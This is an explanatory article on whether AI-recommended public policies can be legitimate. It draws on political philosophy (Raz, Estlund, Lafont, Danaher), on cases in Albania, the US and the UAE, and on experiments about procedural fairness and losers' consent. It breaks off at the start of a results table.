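# Procedural legitimacy of policies recommended by AI systems

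## The basic ideas: legitimacy, deliberation and AI recommendations

A government, law or decision has political legitimacy when it has a rightful claim on people's obedience. Procedural legitimacy is the part of that legitimacy that comes from how officials reached a decision: who had a say, what evidence the officials heard, and whether they followed the rules and explained themselves. Governments have long used advisers, statistics and software to make policy, but an AI system can go further by comparing a very large number of possible policies against a set of goals and recommending the one that scores best.

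Suppose a government with a fixed budget wants fewer road deaths, lower emissions and shorter journeys. Officials give these goals to an AI system, which compares several thousand combinations of speed limits, bus routes, tolls and road repairs and ranks one combination first. The cabinet adopts it a week later. Parliament held no debate, no ministry asked for comments, and no group of citizens saw the plans ranked second and third. Suppose the plan works about as well as the system predicted. Is the policy legitimate? Would people accept it, including the drivers who now pay a toll they would have voted against?

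### Rightful, or only thought rightful

Normative legitimacy is whether an authority or a decision has a rightful claim on people's obedience, which only argument can establish. Surveys and experiments can measure perceived legitimacy, which is whether people regard a decision, or the way officials made it, as rightful.

The legal scholar Engel (2026), in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, draws the same distinction between prescriptive and descriptive legitimacy. On the prescriptive side, he lists the main grounds philosophers have offered for a duty to obey. Locke grounded it in people's actual consent, Rawls in the consent they would give under fair conditions, Hart in fairness and reciprocity, and Raz in the service an authority does for the people under it. An AI-recommended road plan would fare differently under each, since it might serve drivers very well and still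 lack anything resembling their consent.

Elections show how far normative and perceived legitimacy can differ. A ruling party might falsify the count, hide the fraud and then govern competently. Most citizens would believe that it won, pay their taxes and tell a pollster that the government is rightful. Its perceived legitimacy would be high, even though it had no mandate from the voters. Conversely, after an honest count, a losing candidate might persuade millions of followers that the count was crooked, and much of the country would then deny the winner's real mandate.

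Such gaps can last because citizens have little evidence to check their beliefs against. Engel points out that a single voter cannot verify whether her vote influenced who sits in parliament, let alone a particular law. In practice, he argues, perceived legitimacy rests on trust, which is easier to destroy than to build. Openness helps by giving people more evidence, but it can also do harm by making occasional mistakes widely known.

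### Input, throughput and output

Political scientists often divide legitimacy by its source. Fritz Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy, which comes from citizens' influence over those who govern, from output legitimacy, which comes from results. He developed the idea of output legitimacy with the European Union in mind. Voters have only indirect influence over much of what the EU does, but its defenders could argue that it solved problems, for instance by creating a common market. Vivien Schmidt later added throughput legitimacy, which comes from the quality of the process between the vote and the result, including how open it is, how well officials explain themselves, and whether anyone can hold them to account.

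The road plan does well on output, since deaths fall. It does poorly on input, unless one counts the election that put the cabinet in office. How it does on throughput depends on details missing from the story, such as whether the government published the goals it gave the system and whether an outsider could check the ranking.

Procedural fairness is how fairly people think officials made a decision, regardless of what they decided. It is part of perceived legitimacy and is most closely tied to throughput, although people also consider a process unfair when nobody consulted them. Deliberation is an exchange of reasons among people before a decision, with a real chance of changing their minds. It improves throughput when claims have to survive objections, and it adds to input when citizens themselves take part. An AI system's search is not deliberation in this sense, even if it covers many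 considerations and produces fluent reasons, because nobody has had to persuade anyone. Philosophers disagree about whether good results can make up for the lack of deliberation.

In surveys, it is hard to tell whether people want a say in a decision or want to get their way. A 2024 laboratory experiment by Engel, Mittone and colleagues shows why. Participants, mostly students, earned a fixed income by doing a tedious task and then owed 30% of it in tax. By default, the tax was donated to one of ten organisations picked at random. Participants could give up a little of their income to have votes decide instead, under one of three rules: the most popular organisation took everything, the top three shared the money, or every organisation received a share in proportion to its votes. The more influence a rule gave participants, the more they were willing to pay for it, and the more honestly they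 paid their tax.

That result may be weaker support for input legitimacy than it appears. Asked which organisations they expected others to choose, most participants correctly predicted choices that they themselves found acceptable. Engel interprets the result to mean that people bought a say because it was a good way to send the money where they wanted it. The alternative to voting was a random draw, so the experiment does not show what people would pay to take a decision away from a competent expert or a machine. People who say they value a procedure may value the outcome they expect from it, so researchers who want to separate the two have to measure outcome favourability, meaning whether the decision is the one a person wanted.

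### What an AI-recommended policy consists of

Someone first sets goals and decides how to measure them, for example in deaths per year, tonnes of carbon dioxide and average minutes per journey. Because few plans come out best on everything, someone also has to decide how much of one goal to give up for another. A model then predicts what each option would do. It may be a statistical model fitted to past data, a simulation, or a large language model (a system trained on huge amounts of text that can reason about a problem in words). The AI system searches the options, scores them and reports the one with the highest score, perhaps with an explanation. Only the search is purely technical. People choose the goals and the trade-offs, and the system fills in whatever they leave vague.

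That last possibility matters most with language models, which will answer a question like "what is the best transport policy?" without clarifying what "best" means. Engel and his colleagues tested how much the built-in values of such models differ by giving four leading models three versions of the trolley problem, a philosophers' puzzle about sacrificing one life to save several. In the first, an observer can pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one. In the second, she must push a heavy person off a bridge to stop it. In the third, a hospital can save five patients by sacrificing one who would otherwise have lived. All four models chose to intervene more often than human participants did in the lever version. In the other two, Anthropic's Claude was very reluctant to intervene, while the other three models readily sacrificed one life to save five.

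The test shows that two governments could ask two models the same question and receive answers that rest on different moral views, which neither government chose. It does not show how much such differences would change a transport budget, and a ministry will never ask a model about runaway trolleys. Engel worries that companies do not disclose the moral views behind their models' answers, since much of the human feedback they use in training is proprietary.

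He also sees gains. Governments could draw on richer information and simulate several measures before choosing one. They could tailor a measure to different groups of people and adjust it as results come in.

### Deciding a case and setting a policy

A benefits officer who decides whether someone qualifies for housing support is applying rules made by parliament, which sets the income limit and decides how much of the budget goes to housing. Governments automated parts of rule application long ago. Engel's examples are traffic lights, which replaced policemen at junctions, and the software that tax authorities use to pick out suspicious returns.

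The difference matters for legitimacy because a decision on a case can be wrong by the standard of the rule. The woman can appeal, and a tribunal can compare her income with the limit. There is no similar standard for judging the limit. Setting it means choosing between people who need housing and people who pay for it, and those who dislike the choice must seek a remedy through politics, or occasionally in a constitutional court.

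Evidence about one kind of decision may therefore not apply well to the other. Engel summarises research on why people obey laws, which finds that compliance depends most on how the authorities treated a person, or someone close to her, in direct encounters. A driver who faces a new toll has had no such encounter. Much of the work on algorithm aversion, the tendency to prefer a human decision even when an algorithm performs as well or better, likewise concerns personal matters such as loans and university places.

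### AI-alone, hybrid and human arrangements

In an AI-alone arrangement, the AI system's decision takes effect without anyone's approval. In a hybrid arrangement, the AI system proposes and people decide. In a human arrangement, people decide without AI.

Hybrid arrangements vary widely, from a minister who receives five costed plans with their drawbacks and debates them with her colleagues to one who signs the only plan on her desk because she has no staff to check it. Legally, the signature is usually what matters. German constitutional law, in Engel's account, requires that officials who exercise public power owe their appointment to a government that parliament put in office. Exceptions need a special justification, such as a private body's superior expertise. An AI system is not part of that chain of appointment, so its proposals can become policy only if someone who is part of it adopts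 them.

### Three governments that use AI in policy

Albania has made the most far-reaching announcement. In September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, an AI avatar, as a minister. Semafor's *Albania appoints first AI minister to oversee public procurement* (2025) reported that, to eliminate corruption, Diella would award all public tenders, the government contracts that private companies compete for.

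DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) reports that Albania's constitution requires every minister to be a natural person and that the decree appointing the cabinet did not list Diella. On the Albanian Government's list of ministers, Rama "assumes responsibility" for the virtual AI ministry, so a human formally answers for whatever Diella does.

Officials announced Diella as an AI-alone arrangement, but as far as the public can see, it has also done far less than they promised so far. It began as a chatbot on the government's online services portal, and in February 2026 Shehu (2026), in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*, reported that it was technically still a chatbot, with no public evidence that it made decisions by itself. By August, the government had still not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders, according to IntelliNews'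 *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). Rama presented a new model of centralised procurement on 17 November, and Kiko (2026), in *Prezantohet modeli i ri i Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*, described Diella's role in it as helping businesses.

In December 2025 the US Department of Transportation showed its staff how Google's Gemini, a large language model, could draft federal regulations, as ProPublica reported from department records and interviews with six employees. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, wanted rules to go from idea to finished draft within 30 days and thought Gemini's part should take no more than 20 minutes. "We want good enough," he told colleagues, according to meeting notes. The presenter said that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the writing and that staff would do the rest. One employee recalled that the sample document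 lacked the text of the regulation itself. Staff had already used AI to draft a Federal Aviation Administration rule, which was still unpublished at the time.

The department's staff check the draft, the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs reviews it, and the department formally decides by issuing the rule under its own authority. Whether this arrangement is hybrid in practice depends on how well people check the draft. Engel thinks the false statements that language models sometimes invent are probably not a great danger in rule-making, because a human supervisor is likely to notice them. This assumes the supervisor has the time and knowledge to check. The department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since January 2025, including more than 100 lawyers, and one employee understood the presenter to mean that staff would become proofreaders.

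US law also requires agencies to base their rules on reasoned decision-making, which amounts to a legal test of throughput. Officials may fail it if they cannot reconstruct why a draft contains one option rather than another. Newhouse (2026), in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, described mounting concern that AI could make agency decisions harder to explain and defend. In August 2026 former federal officials warned that courts might overturn agency actions taken with AI's help, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists (SEJ) notice *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026).

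In June 2025, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the United Arab Emirates' Council of Ministers and of the boards of all federal bodies and government companies from January 2026, according to the Dubai Media Office. Its task is to support decision-making and analyse the councils' decisions in real time, but the ministers and board members still decide. Maryam Al Hammadi, the cabinet's secretary-general, said in Davos that AI may inform decisions but that responsibility and authority must stay "firmly human" (UAE Cabinet, *Maryam Al Hammadi*, 2026).

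People formally make the decisions in all three countries, so there are almost no real policies that show how citizens would react to AI deciding alone. Researchers have therefore studied reactions to hypothetical policies.

### What an invented scenario can show

In a typical survey experiment, participants read a short description of a decision and then rate it. One group might read that the cabinet chose a road plan itself, another that the cabinet picked it from options an AI system had suggested, and a third that the AI system chose it. The rest of the text is identical, and participants are randomly assigned a version. If the groups are large enough, a clear difference in their average ratings can be attributed to the one detail that varied. Such a clean comparison is almost never possible in real politics, because a government that hands decisions to AI usually changes much else at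 the same time.

The method measures only perceived legitimacy, so the ratings can't establish whether the road plan is in fact legitimate. Participants also won't have to pay the toll, and it is easier to say one would accept a decision than to accept it. It is also unclear what they picture when they read "an AI system", since some may think of a chatbot that makes things up and others of something close to infallible.

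An invented scenario also leaves out the political disputes around a real system. When Rama gave Diella the floor in parliament, opposition members who already disputed the result of that year's election walked out. Prosecutors later accused senior officials at the agency that built Diella of rigging tenders. The suspect contracts did not include Diella's own development, and by August 2026 nobody had been indicted. Even so, the media scholar Mark Marku told Shehu that such allegations inevitably affect how credible the system looks. A participant who reads three sentences about an unnamed AI system in an unnamed country reacts to the idea of AI in government, while Albanians have to judge the system together with the people who run it.

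## Can better results justify a policy nobody deliberated on?

A driver who has to pay the new toll might ask why she should obey a plan that nobody debated. The cabinet could answer that the plan works, and that plans from the same AI system usually do. Whether that answer is good enough is a question about normative legitimacy, so the cabinet needs an argument. The strongest one has three premises:

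1. Some policies are better than others, by a standard that does not depend on how anyone chose them.
2. An AI system finds the better policies more reliably than citizens or legislators do.
3. The most reliable procedure available is legitimate.

If all three are true, the government may rightfully impose whatever the system recommends without deliberation. This holds even for recommendations that turn out badly, because the argument bases legitimacy on the system's general reliability. The cabinet needs the argument to cover those cases because the driver has to know this week whether she must pay, and nobody will know for years whether the toll saved lives.

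Plato gave a similar argument for rule by philosophers. The philosopher David Estlund calls rule by those who know best "epistocracy". *Estlund on Epistocracy* sorts democrats' replies by the step of the argument they reject. Many deny that political questions have true answers. Others say that knowledge of the answers is spread evenly through the population. Estlund accepts that some people know better but denies that this entitles them to rule. AI weakens the second reply most, since an AI system could know more than every citizen even if no citizen knew more than another.

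### Are some policies better, whoever chooses them?

Few people who object to a law think politics is only a matter of opinion. Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, relies on a minimal idea of truth, in which if gender discrimination is unjust, then it is true that it is unjust. Anyone who accepts this also accepts that a government can make wrong decisions, whatever procedure it uses. *Authority and Expertise* adds that it is hard to make sense of how we criticise politicians or choose between candidates if there is no political expertise. Deliberation also depends on the possibility of truth. Jürgen Habermas, in a comment quoted by Lafont (2020) in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, pointed out that exchanging reasons about moral claims would be pointless if none of them could be true.

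Estlund also argues that results matter even to people who defend elections only as a fair procedure. If a country replaced every vote with a coin flip, citizens would have equal influence over the outcome, since none would have any, and the country would save a great deal of time and money. Yet hardly anyone would accept this as a substitute for democracy. Estlund infers that people want the process to take account of citizens' views partly because they expect those views to lead to better decisions than chance would.

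The political scientists König and Wenzelburger (2021) raise a different objection in *Between technochauvinism and human‑centrism*. They think people first have to work out, through politics, what counts as a good result. A bank that trains a model to predict who will repay a loan can check it against the known outcomes of past loans, which programmers call the ground truth. Abortion law has no ground truth, because people disagree about what the problem is. Even goals that nearly everyone shares, such as less crime, conflict with other goals. Predictive policing, which sends patrols where software predicts crime, might reduce crime but also restrict civil liberties, and there is no common unit for comparing the two.

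They give two further reasons for doubt. It is often hard to tell whether a policy caused an improvement, and political decisions rarely recur in circumstances similar enough to learn from. These reasons show that good policies are hard to identify, which is also a problem for human decision-makers, but they don't show that better policies don't exist. The lack of repetition also matters less than it did in 2021, because newer models can reason about an unfamiliar situation without thousands of similar past cases. The point about goals remains more convincing, because a language model can argue fluently for one goal over another, but there is still no list of correct answers to check its judgement against.

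König and Wenzelburger see a place for AI in choosing how to reach goals that a democratic process has already set. The US Food and Drug Administration, for instance, has piloted software that searches reports of bad reactions to drugs already on the market, and some Danish municipalities use AI to predict where elderly people will need help. Parliament might likewise set the goals for roads and let the system search for ways to meet them.

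In practice, goals and instruments are hard to separate. A toll is a way of reducing traffic, but it is also a decision that people with less money will drive less. König and Wenzelburger concede that discretion returns when someone turns a goal into something a machine can measure. The system also may not follow its instructions closely. Engel's team told language models to reason about trolley problems from duties, total benefit, or a balance of the two. Gemini adjusted readily, Mistral's model adjusted somewhat, and Meta's Llama hardly changed. The team had difficulty getting Claude to decide by total benefit. A ministry could run similar tests before trusting a model with its goals.

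A plan that causes more deaths, more emissions and longer journeys than another is worse, whoever chooses it. Once such plans are ruled out, the best one left depends on how much weight each goal gets, so a minister who says the AI found the best policy still has to say whose weights it used.

### Does an AI system know better than a crowd?

The political theorist Hélène Landemore defends democracy partly by its results. As Lafont (2020) summarises her argument in *A militant defence of democracy*, citizens bring different experiences and ways of thinking, and this variety helps a group find good answers. Two mathematical results often appear in such arguments.

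The Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem concerns a choice between a right and a wrong answer. If each voter independently has a 55% chance of being right, a majority of 101 voters is right about 84% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 voters more than 99.9% of the time. Lu Hong and Scott Page proved that, under certain assumptions, a randomly chosen group solves problems better than a group of the best individuals. In their model, each person searches for a better solution in her own way and stops when she can't see an improvement. The best individuals often think alike and so get stuck in the same places, while someone in a varied group can usually find a further improvement.

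Both results depend on conditions that rarely hold in politics. Estlund thinks there are fatal obstacles to applying Condorcet's theorem to democracy, and one obvious difficulty is that voters who follow the same news share the same mistakes. This difficulty is worse for AI, because asking one model the same question a thousand times does not produce a thousand independent judgements, and Engel notes that rival models have probably learned from similar data. If most ministries consulted the same two or three models, one shared error could affect many policies at once.

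Hong and Page's theorem, however, compares groups of people with one another. An AI system that searches thousands of plans by many methods supplies much of the variety that a diverse group would. When the goal is clear and data are plentiful, it should outperform both the diverse group and the experts.

Citizens still know things that nobody has written down. A nurse might know, for example, that the last bus leaves ten minutes before her shift ends, and the system will learn this only if someone asks her. But a government could collect such knowledge in a survey and pass it to the system without giving citizens a vote. With strong AI, much of Landemore's case for letting citizens decide therefore becomes a case for consulting them. Lafont finds a related weakness in the argument even without AI. If citizens matter for what they know, a representative sample is enough, and the millions outside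 it aren't needed.

In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher warns against rule by algorithm but accepts that algorithms already predict better than human experts in some fields. Evidence that an AI system is more reliable is likely to be strongest for small, repeated decisions. A tax agency, for example, can audit the returns its software picked and compare them with a random batch. The evidence is likely to be weakest for large reforms, which are the decisions people most want to debate. A country can adopt only one national road plan at a time, so nobody sees how the others would have done.

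Data about the past can also carry old injustices forward. In König and Wenzelburger's example, policing software that learns from arrest records will keep sending patrols to neighbourhoods that officers already over-policed, unless someone corrects for it. Danaher reports a counterargument from the legal scholar Tal Zarsky, who thinks that limiting officials' discretion can protect minorities from their unconscious bias. Danaher does not endorse it, since designers can build their own biases into a system, but he thinks careful design could make some automated decisions fairer than human ones.

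### From knowing best to having authority

If an AI system really is more reliable, the best support for obeying it comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's "service conception", which holds that an authority is legitimate because it helps people do what they already have reason to do. *The Problem of Authority* revises this view and defends it against critics. Its central condition, which philosophers call the normal justification thesis, is that a person would act better on the reasons that apply to her if she let the authority guide her than if she did not. For example, a driver has good reason to avoid hitting cyclists but can't study the accident record of every junction, so a speed limit set by someone who has studied those records helps her. The condition doesn't require the authority to be human or elected, so an AI system could meet it.

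Another of Raz's conditions is that getting the matter right must be more important than deciding it for oneself. Software might choose a better husband for a woman than she would, but it would have no authority to make her marry him. A democrat can argue that a community's basic priorities are like marriage, and much of the dispute between Raz's followers and democrats is about whether they are. Raz also requires that people be able to know that the authority is legitimate. Placani's *Joseph Raz’s Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* criticises this condition, arguing among other things that the normal justification thesis gives people reason only to act as if an authority were legitimate. If the condition holds, a system with a secret track record cannot have authority over drivers, however accurate it is.

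The service conception is also hard to apply to laws, because it assesses authority separately for each person. A traffic engineer who knows the local junctions better than the system does has less reason to defer to it than her neighbour has, yet both must pay the toll. *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* argues that the normal justification thesis does not capture the conditions under which a democratic authority is legitimate.

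Estlund calls the inference from knowledge to authority the expert/boss fallacy. A doctor may know which operation a patient needs, but her right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Estlund asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Replying to the economist Bryan Caplan in Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), he argued that even if economists know best, it does not follow that they should get more votes.

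Estlund's reason is that political authority needs a justification that all qualified points of view can accept. Some points of view do not qualify because their objections carry no moral weight, such as the belief that one's race has a right to rule others. A mistaken view can still qualify. If knowledge gave authority, and one religion were true and had consequences for politics, its believers could rightfully rule everyone who sincerely doubted it. In a reply to commentators, Estlund (2009) explained that he preferred "qualified" to John Rawls's term "reasonable" because it is blander and less misleading. The drawback is that his term leaves open which views qualify, and much of his argument depends on the answer.

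Doubts about an AI system would surely qualify as reasonable today. Engel points out that private companies developed all the leading models, that nearly all of these companies are American or Chinese, and that nobody knows how much their governments have influenced the design. A Kenyan or a Belgian could therefore distrust such a model without being crazy or vicious.

These doubts could fade, however. Estlund defends democracy as better than random and as the most accurate of the procedures that are generally acceptable. If an AI system built up such a good public record that no one with a qualified view could still doubt it, it would join the acceptable procedures, and his formula would then seem to favour it over a vote. The system would not have to rule over everything. Danaher, following the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, notes that a group may know best on only a few decisions,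 or only for a while. A system that decides when to close a bridge in a flood hardly resembles a ruling class, and for such narrow questions reliability may eventually be enough. On taxes or abortion, no record could persuade everyone with a qualified view, because people would disagree about whether the record was good.

### Decisions that people cannot follow

Danaher uses "algocracy" for a system of government in which algorithms structure and limit the ways people can take part. Software can do this just by selecting and arranging the facts a minister sees. He argues that legitimate decision-making must let people participate and understand. In his view, growing reliance on algorithms leaves less room for both, so it threatens legitimacy even when it improves results.

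Danaher's example is an Amazon warehouse where software puts each item wherever there is space. Unrelated products end up side by side, the warehouse runs more efficiently, and the workers can't find anything without the software. They know what the system is for, but nobody could follow its workings in detail. Danaher fears that a series of sensible steps will make public decision-making just as hard to follow. He thinks citizens must be able to examine the factors a tax system uses to find likely evaders, not just know its purpose, although they don't need every detail. Trade secrets, models that form their own rules, and programs built on top of other programs make this difficult.

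Human officials are opaque too. Engel acknowledges this about human brains, but adds that people have thousands of years of experience in dealing with one another and very little with language models. Today's models can explain their answers in plain words, though the stated reasons may differ from whatever produced the answer. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) questions the principle behind Danaher's argument. It argues that opacity undermines legitimacy only because it leads to violations of the public's rights and of obligations towards the public, and that algorithms do not seem to be bound by those obligations in the relevant sense. This may help to defend an arrangement in which AI decides alone, but it offers little support to a cabinet that adopts an AI system's plan, because ministers owe the public an explanation wherever the plan came from.

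Lafont's objection would apply even if the AI system were perfectly transparent. She argues against "blind deference", which means obeying someone without any reason to expect their decisions to match those one would make oneself, given the relevant information. A voter who knows nothing about monetary policy does not defer blindly when she follows a party that shares her values. But a driver who defers to an AI system only because it is usually right is still deferring blindly, because even a correct decision may go against what she cares about.

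Lafont thinks a citizen cannot simply adopt correctness as her own goal. Suppose she accepts a reliable source's word that legalising gene editing of embryos is correct. It might be correct because the technique is harmless, because its benefits outweigh serious risks, or because utilitarianism is true. Each reason would require her to change different beliefs. Until she knows the reason, she can obey the decision but cannot make it her own.

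Lafont applies the same argument to citizens' assemblies. Members often change their minds drastically as they deliberate, so people who stayed at home have no more reason to think the majority shares their values than to think the minority does. She imagines a proposal that would have won 65% of the vote but instead wins 80%, because people with no opinion copied an assembly's recommendation. Its opponents then appear to face more public support than the proposal really has. She would keep assemblies, but as a source of information and arguments for everyone else. Her standard is demanding, since hardly anyone examines most of the laws they obey. She addresses this partly by accepting that citizens can rely on representatives and other informational shortcuts, and partly by insisting that they must be able to contest decisions in public and in court.

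Parliament could answer some of these worries by attaching conditions to the use of AI. It could pass a law listing the questions the system may handle, and take a question back when it wished. It could fund enough public education that citizens roughly understood what the system does. Anyone affected could challenge the results, and parliament could examine the policy's effects on people's rights even if the model's inner workings stayed obscure. An algorithm might then improve public argument. For example, with an estimate of how many refugees a stricter asylum rule would send back to torture, the rule's supporters would have to face its consequences. These conditions make AI easier to reconcile with democracy by adding public understanding and parliamentary control, so anyone who insists on them can no longer claim that reliable results are enough.

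### An oracle that predicts the assembly

Suppose an AI system aims to match citizens' judgment instead of finding the correct policy. A government would normally invite 150 people, chosen by lot, to spend six weekends hearing evidence about roads. This time it asks a hypothetical oracle, which predicts exactly how they would vote after the six weekends: 97 would support a lower toll with more buses, and 53 would oppose it. AI representatives, agents that speak for one person in a discussion or vote, are real systems that resemble the oracle but are much less accurate. The government adopts the policy and saves several months. What, if anything, have people lost because the assembly never met?

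An oracle that correctly predicts what a 150-person citizens' assembly would decide reaches the same decision, including any mistake the assembly would have made. But 150 people did not learn about transport or go home and argue with their neighbours, so the next public debate will be slightly worse. If the oracle also produces the discussion that would have taken place, outsiders can at least read the arguments. But anyone who cares only about accuracy should wonder why the government is copying 150 amateurs when it could use a system that finds better policies. Anyone who prefers the oracle to that system already thinks it matters that the decision matches what citizens themselves would decide.

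Convening an assembly also expresses respect, because it treats citizens as people to whom the government owes reasons. Lafont holds that citizens have a right to take part, whatever they know, because the law will coerce them. By that standard, predicting that someone would be persuaded can't replace persuading her. Doctors act on their best guess about an unconscious patient's wishes, but they have to ask a patient who is awake, however sure they are of her answer. Relying on an oracle might likewise be acceptable in an emergency but insulting when there is time to convene an assembly.

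One difficulty with this answer is that almost nobody attends an assembly. In a country of ten million, a 150-person assembly leaves out 9,999,850 people, who would also be left out if an oracle replaced it. This fits Lafont's view that an assembly with power to decide for everyone already bypasses the public. On her view, the public would lose little if an oracle replaced such an assembly. An assembly that exists to inform public debate is harder to replace. The government could publish the arguments the oracle predicts, but people may care less about reasons that nobody actually held.

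Accountability is the largest loss in any realistic version of the scenario, because nobody could assume that the oracle was right, and someone would own it and report its predictions. If a government misreported an assembly's vote, the 150 members would notice, but no such group would be there to notice a false prediction. The government could reduce this risk by convening real assemblies for a random share of decisions. If the oracle were wrong one time in ten, 22 such checks would have about a 90% chance of exposing at least one error.

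Lafont would warn against idealising the assembly. Its members represent only themselves and do not answer to other citizens, whereas ministers who adopt a prediction still face the voters. She values public contestation because it gives the losing side specific reasons, which they can attack the next time. The 53 predicted opponents, and the drivers who agree with them, would get no such reasons from a count alone.

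Criminal trials show the same problem more vividly. Estlund argues that a jury's verdict binds people, even when it is wrong, because of the procedure that produced it, including that procedure's tendency to reach the truth. An oracle that perfectly predicted jury verdicts would be just as accurate, but most people would still refuse to let the state imprison someone without a trial. If they are right, a procedure contributes something beyond accuracy and general acceptance of that accuracy, and Estlund would need to explain what it is.

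### When AI advises and elected people decide

A government might reply that these objections don't apply to it, because its AI system only advises and elected officials decide. This is a good reply to Estlund, since an expert who only advises does not rule. It also fits Lafont's view of expertise. She writes that in the pandemic, doctors and economists could describe the hard choices, but citizens had to decide which economic risks were worth taking to save lives. Landa and Pevnick (2019) go further and argue that a well-functioning representative democracy already produces a form of epistocratic rule, through mechanisms that avoid the standard objections to epistocracy. An AI adviser could fit into such a system, because the officials who used it would still depend on votes.

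But approval can become a formality. European data protection law has long given people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. That right applies to decisions about individuals, such as whether they are creditworthy, so it would not cover a policy like a toll. Danaher doubts that human review achieves much anyway. A reviewer can't check a system whose workings no human can follow. If only specialists can follow them, ministers, judges and citizens will depend on those specialists to explain them, which brings back rule by experts.

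A further problem is that the better an AI system's policies are, the harder it is to say what a minister's approval of them is for. Danaher describes chess teams of humans and computers in which top-ranked players could be at a disadvantage because they were too inclined to second-guess the machine. Similarly, a minister who overrules a more reliable adviser will usually make the result worse. She also has personal reasons to go along with the system, since she will be blamed if she overrules it and people die, but can point to its recommendation if she approves a bad plan.

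The most promising answer separates the system's forecasts from its value judgments. A citizen may have little reason to replace the system's forecast of road deaths with her own, but she has good reason to ask why it valued a minute of drivers' time so highly. To question that choice, she needs to see the weights it used and some plans it would have recommended under different weights.

Politicians can also misuse advice without deferring to it. König and Wenzelburger describe a data dashboard in Milan that could have helped the city improve its services. Ahead of the Expo 2015 world fair, political actors interfered with it to make the city look good. Ministers who accept AI advice only when it suits them are still making the decisions, but the public loses the better results that justified using AI.

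Approval adds legitimacy to a plan when the people giving it could realistically have refused and must defend the choice in public with their own reasons. A minister who is given only one plan, and has no staff to check it, could hardly have refused. For a driver affected by the plan, her signature therefore adds very little legitimacy beyond what the system's ranking had already provided.

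## How much procedure matters to people who dislike the result

A driver who pays a toll she would have voted against may have good reason to complain that nobody deliberated on it. Whether deliberation would have made her more willing to accept the toll is a separate question, about perceived legitimacy. Experiments on policy decisions suggest that fair procedures do less to make people accept decisions they dislike than was assumed for decades, at least for single decisions.

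### Why a fair process should help

Procedural fairness theory grew out of research on legal disputes. In the 1970s the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker compared ways of running a trial. They found that people preferred procedures in which the two sides presented their own cases over ones in which the judge controlled the investigation. They explained this preference by arguing that people who can present their own case have a better chance of a fair decision, and perhaps of the decision they want.

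In 1988 the social psychologists Allan Lind and Tom Tyler argued that people also value a hearing for its own sake, because it shows that the authorities respect them as members of the community. In later experiments, participants often rated a process as fairer when they could speak, even if they had no power over the decision.

Researchers usually study three qualities of a process. Voice is the chance to give one's views before the decision. Neutrality, or consistency, means officials do not favour one side. Dignity means they treat people with respect. A ministry that ignored letters about a toll, exempted the minister's own district and called protesters selfish would fail on all three.

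People who cannot assess a policy themselves may also judge it by whether the process was fair. A driver may not know whether a complicated road plan is good for her, but she can tell whether the ministry listened to people like her and may rely on that instead.

On this theory, a government can make a painful policy acceptable by using a fair procedure to decide it. Tyler has advised authorities to act in ways that lead people to see their procedures as just. The psychologist Robert MacCoun saw the same evidence as a warning that people who care that much about fair procedures are easy to manipulate. For example, a ministry that had already settled on its AI system's plan could hold a consultation just to calm the plan's opponents.

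But most of this research concerns decisions on individual cases, such as a court judgment or a refused building permit, and its findings may not apply to a policy like the toll.

### Losers' consent

Losers' consent is the acceptance of a decision by people whose side lost. The term comes from research on elections, where democracy depends on defeated voters recognising the result. It is the hard test of any procedure because winners' acceptance is weak evidence that a procedure is legitimate. For example, a driver who wanted a toll will probably accept it whether a parliament, a minister or a machine chose it.

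Losing on a policy can also be harder to bear than losing an election. Election losers get another chance within a few years. Kern, Marien and Muradova note in *The effect of accumulated losses on perceptions of legitimacy* that a government is unlikely to reopen a question soon after a referendum, so the losers may remain losers indefinitely. Yet, as Remcho observes in *Determinants of Citizens’ Acceptance of Salient Policy Decisions*, researchers have mostly studied losers' consent in elections, even though governments usually adopt policies without citizens taking part directly.

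### Outcome against procedure in 28 experiments

The main challenge to procedural fairness theory comes from Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues (2016), in *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*. Of the 500 articles on the theory that they reviewed, only 52 reported experiments that varied the procedure, and only three of those measured whether people accepted the decision.

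In procedural fairness theory, the way officials decide affects how fair people think the process was, and that judgement affects whether they accept the decision. Because procedure has to work through both steps, its effect on acceptance is roughly the product of the two effects, and is small if either is weak.

Esaiasson and colleagues added outcome favourability to this chain. People accept a decision more easily when it is the one they wanted, and they also think better of the process. Losers tend to find fault with how the decision was made. People can favour or oppose an outcome for reasons other than self-interest. For example, someone may oppose a congestion charge because she thinks it is unfair to poor people who have no alternative to driving.

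The team ran 27 main experiments in Sweden. In 18 of them, participants gave their view on a policy, usually a ban on religious symbols in local schools. They then read what the decision was and whether citizens in a referendum, local politicians or expert administrators had made it. In the other nine, the researchers gave school classes an average of about $290 each to donate to Doctors Without Borders or spend on a celebration, and varied how the choice was made. Afterwards, participants rated how fair the process was and how willing they were to accept and comply with the decision.

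In an experiment with 312 travellers at Gothenburg's central station, getting the decision they wanted on religious symbols raised participants' acceptance by roughly 2.4 points on a seven-point scale, while letting citizens decide by referendum, rather than administrators, raised it by roughly 0.6. On a scale from 0 to 1, these effects are 0.397 and 0.097. The referendum raised perceived fairness by 0.285, and moving from the bottom to the top of the fairness scale went with a 0.378 rise in acceptance. Multiplying the two gives an effect through fairness of 0.108, which a tiny negative direct effect reduces to 0.097. Getting one's way raised acceptance by 0.323 directly and by another 0.074 through perceived fairness.

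To check that the pattern was not limited to students and invented issues, the team ran another experiment with 1,001 adults from a random sample of Swedes. The team asked them about a local ban on begging, which was then a heated national issue. The table compares this experiment with three of the main ones.

| What the researchers varied | Participants | Effect of the procedure on acceptance | Effect of getting one's way |
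|---|---|---|---|
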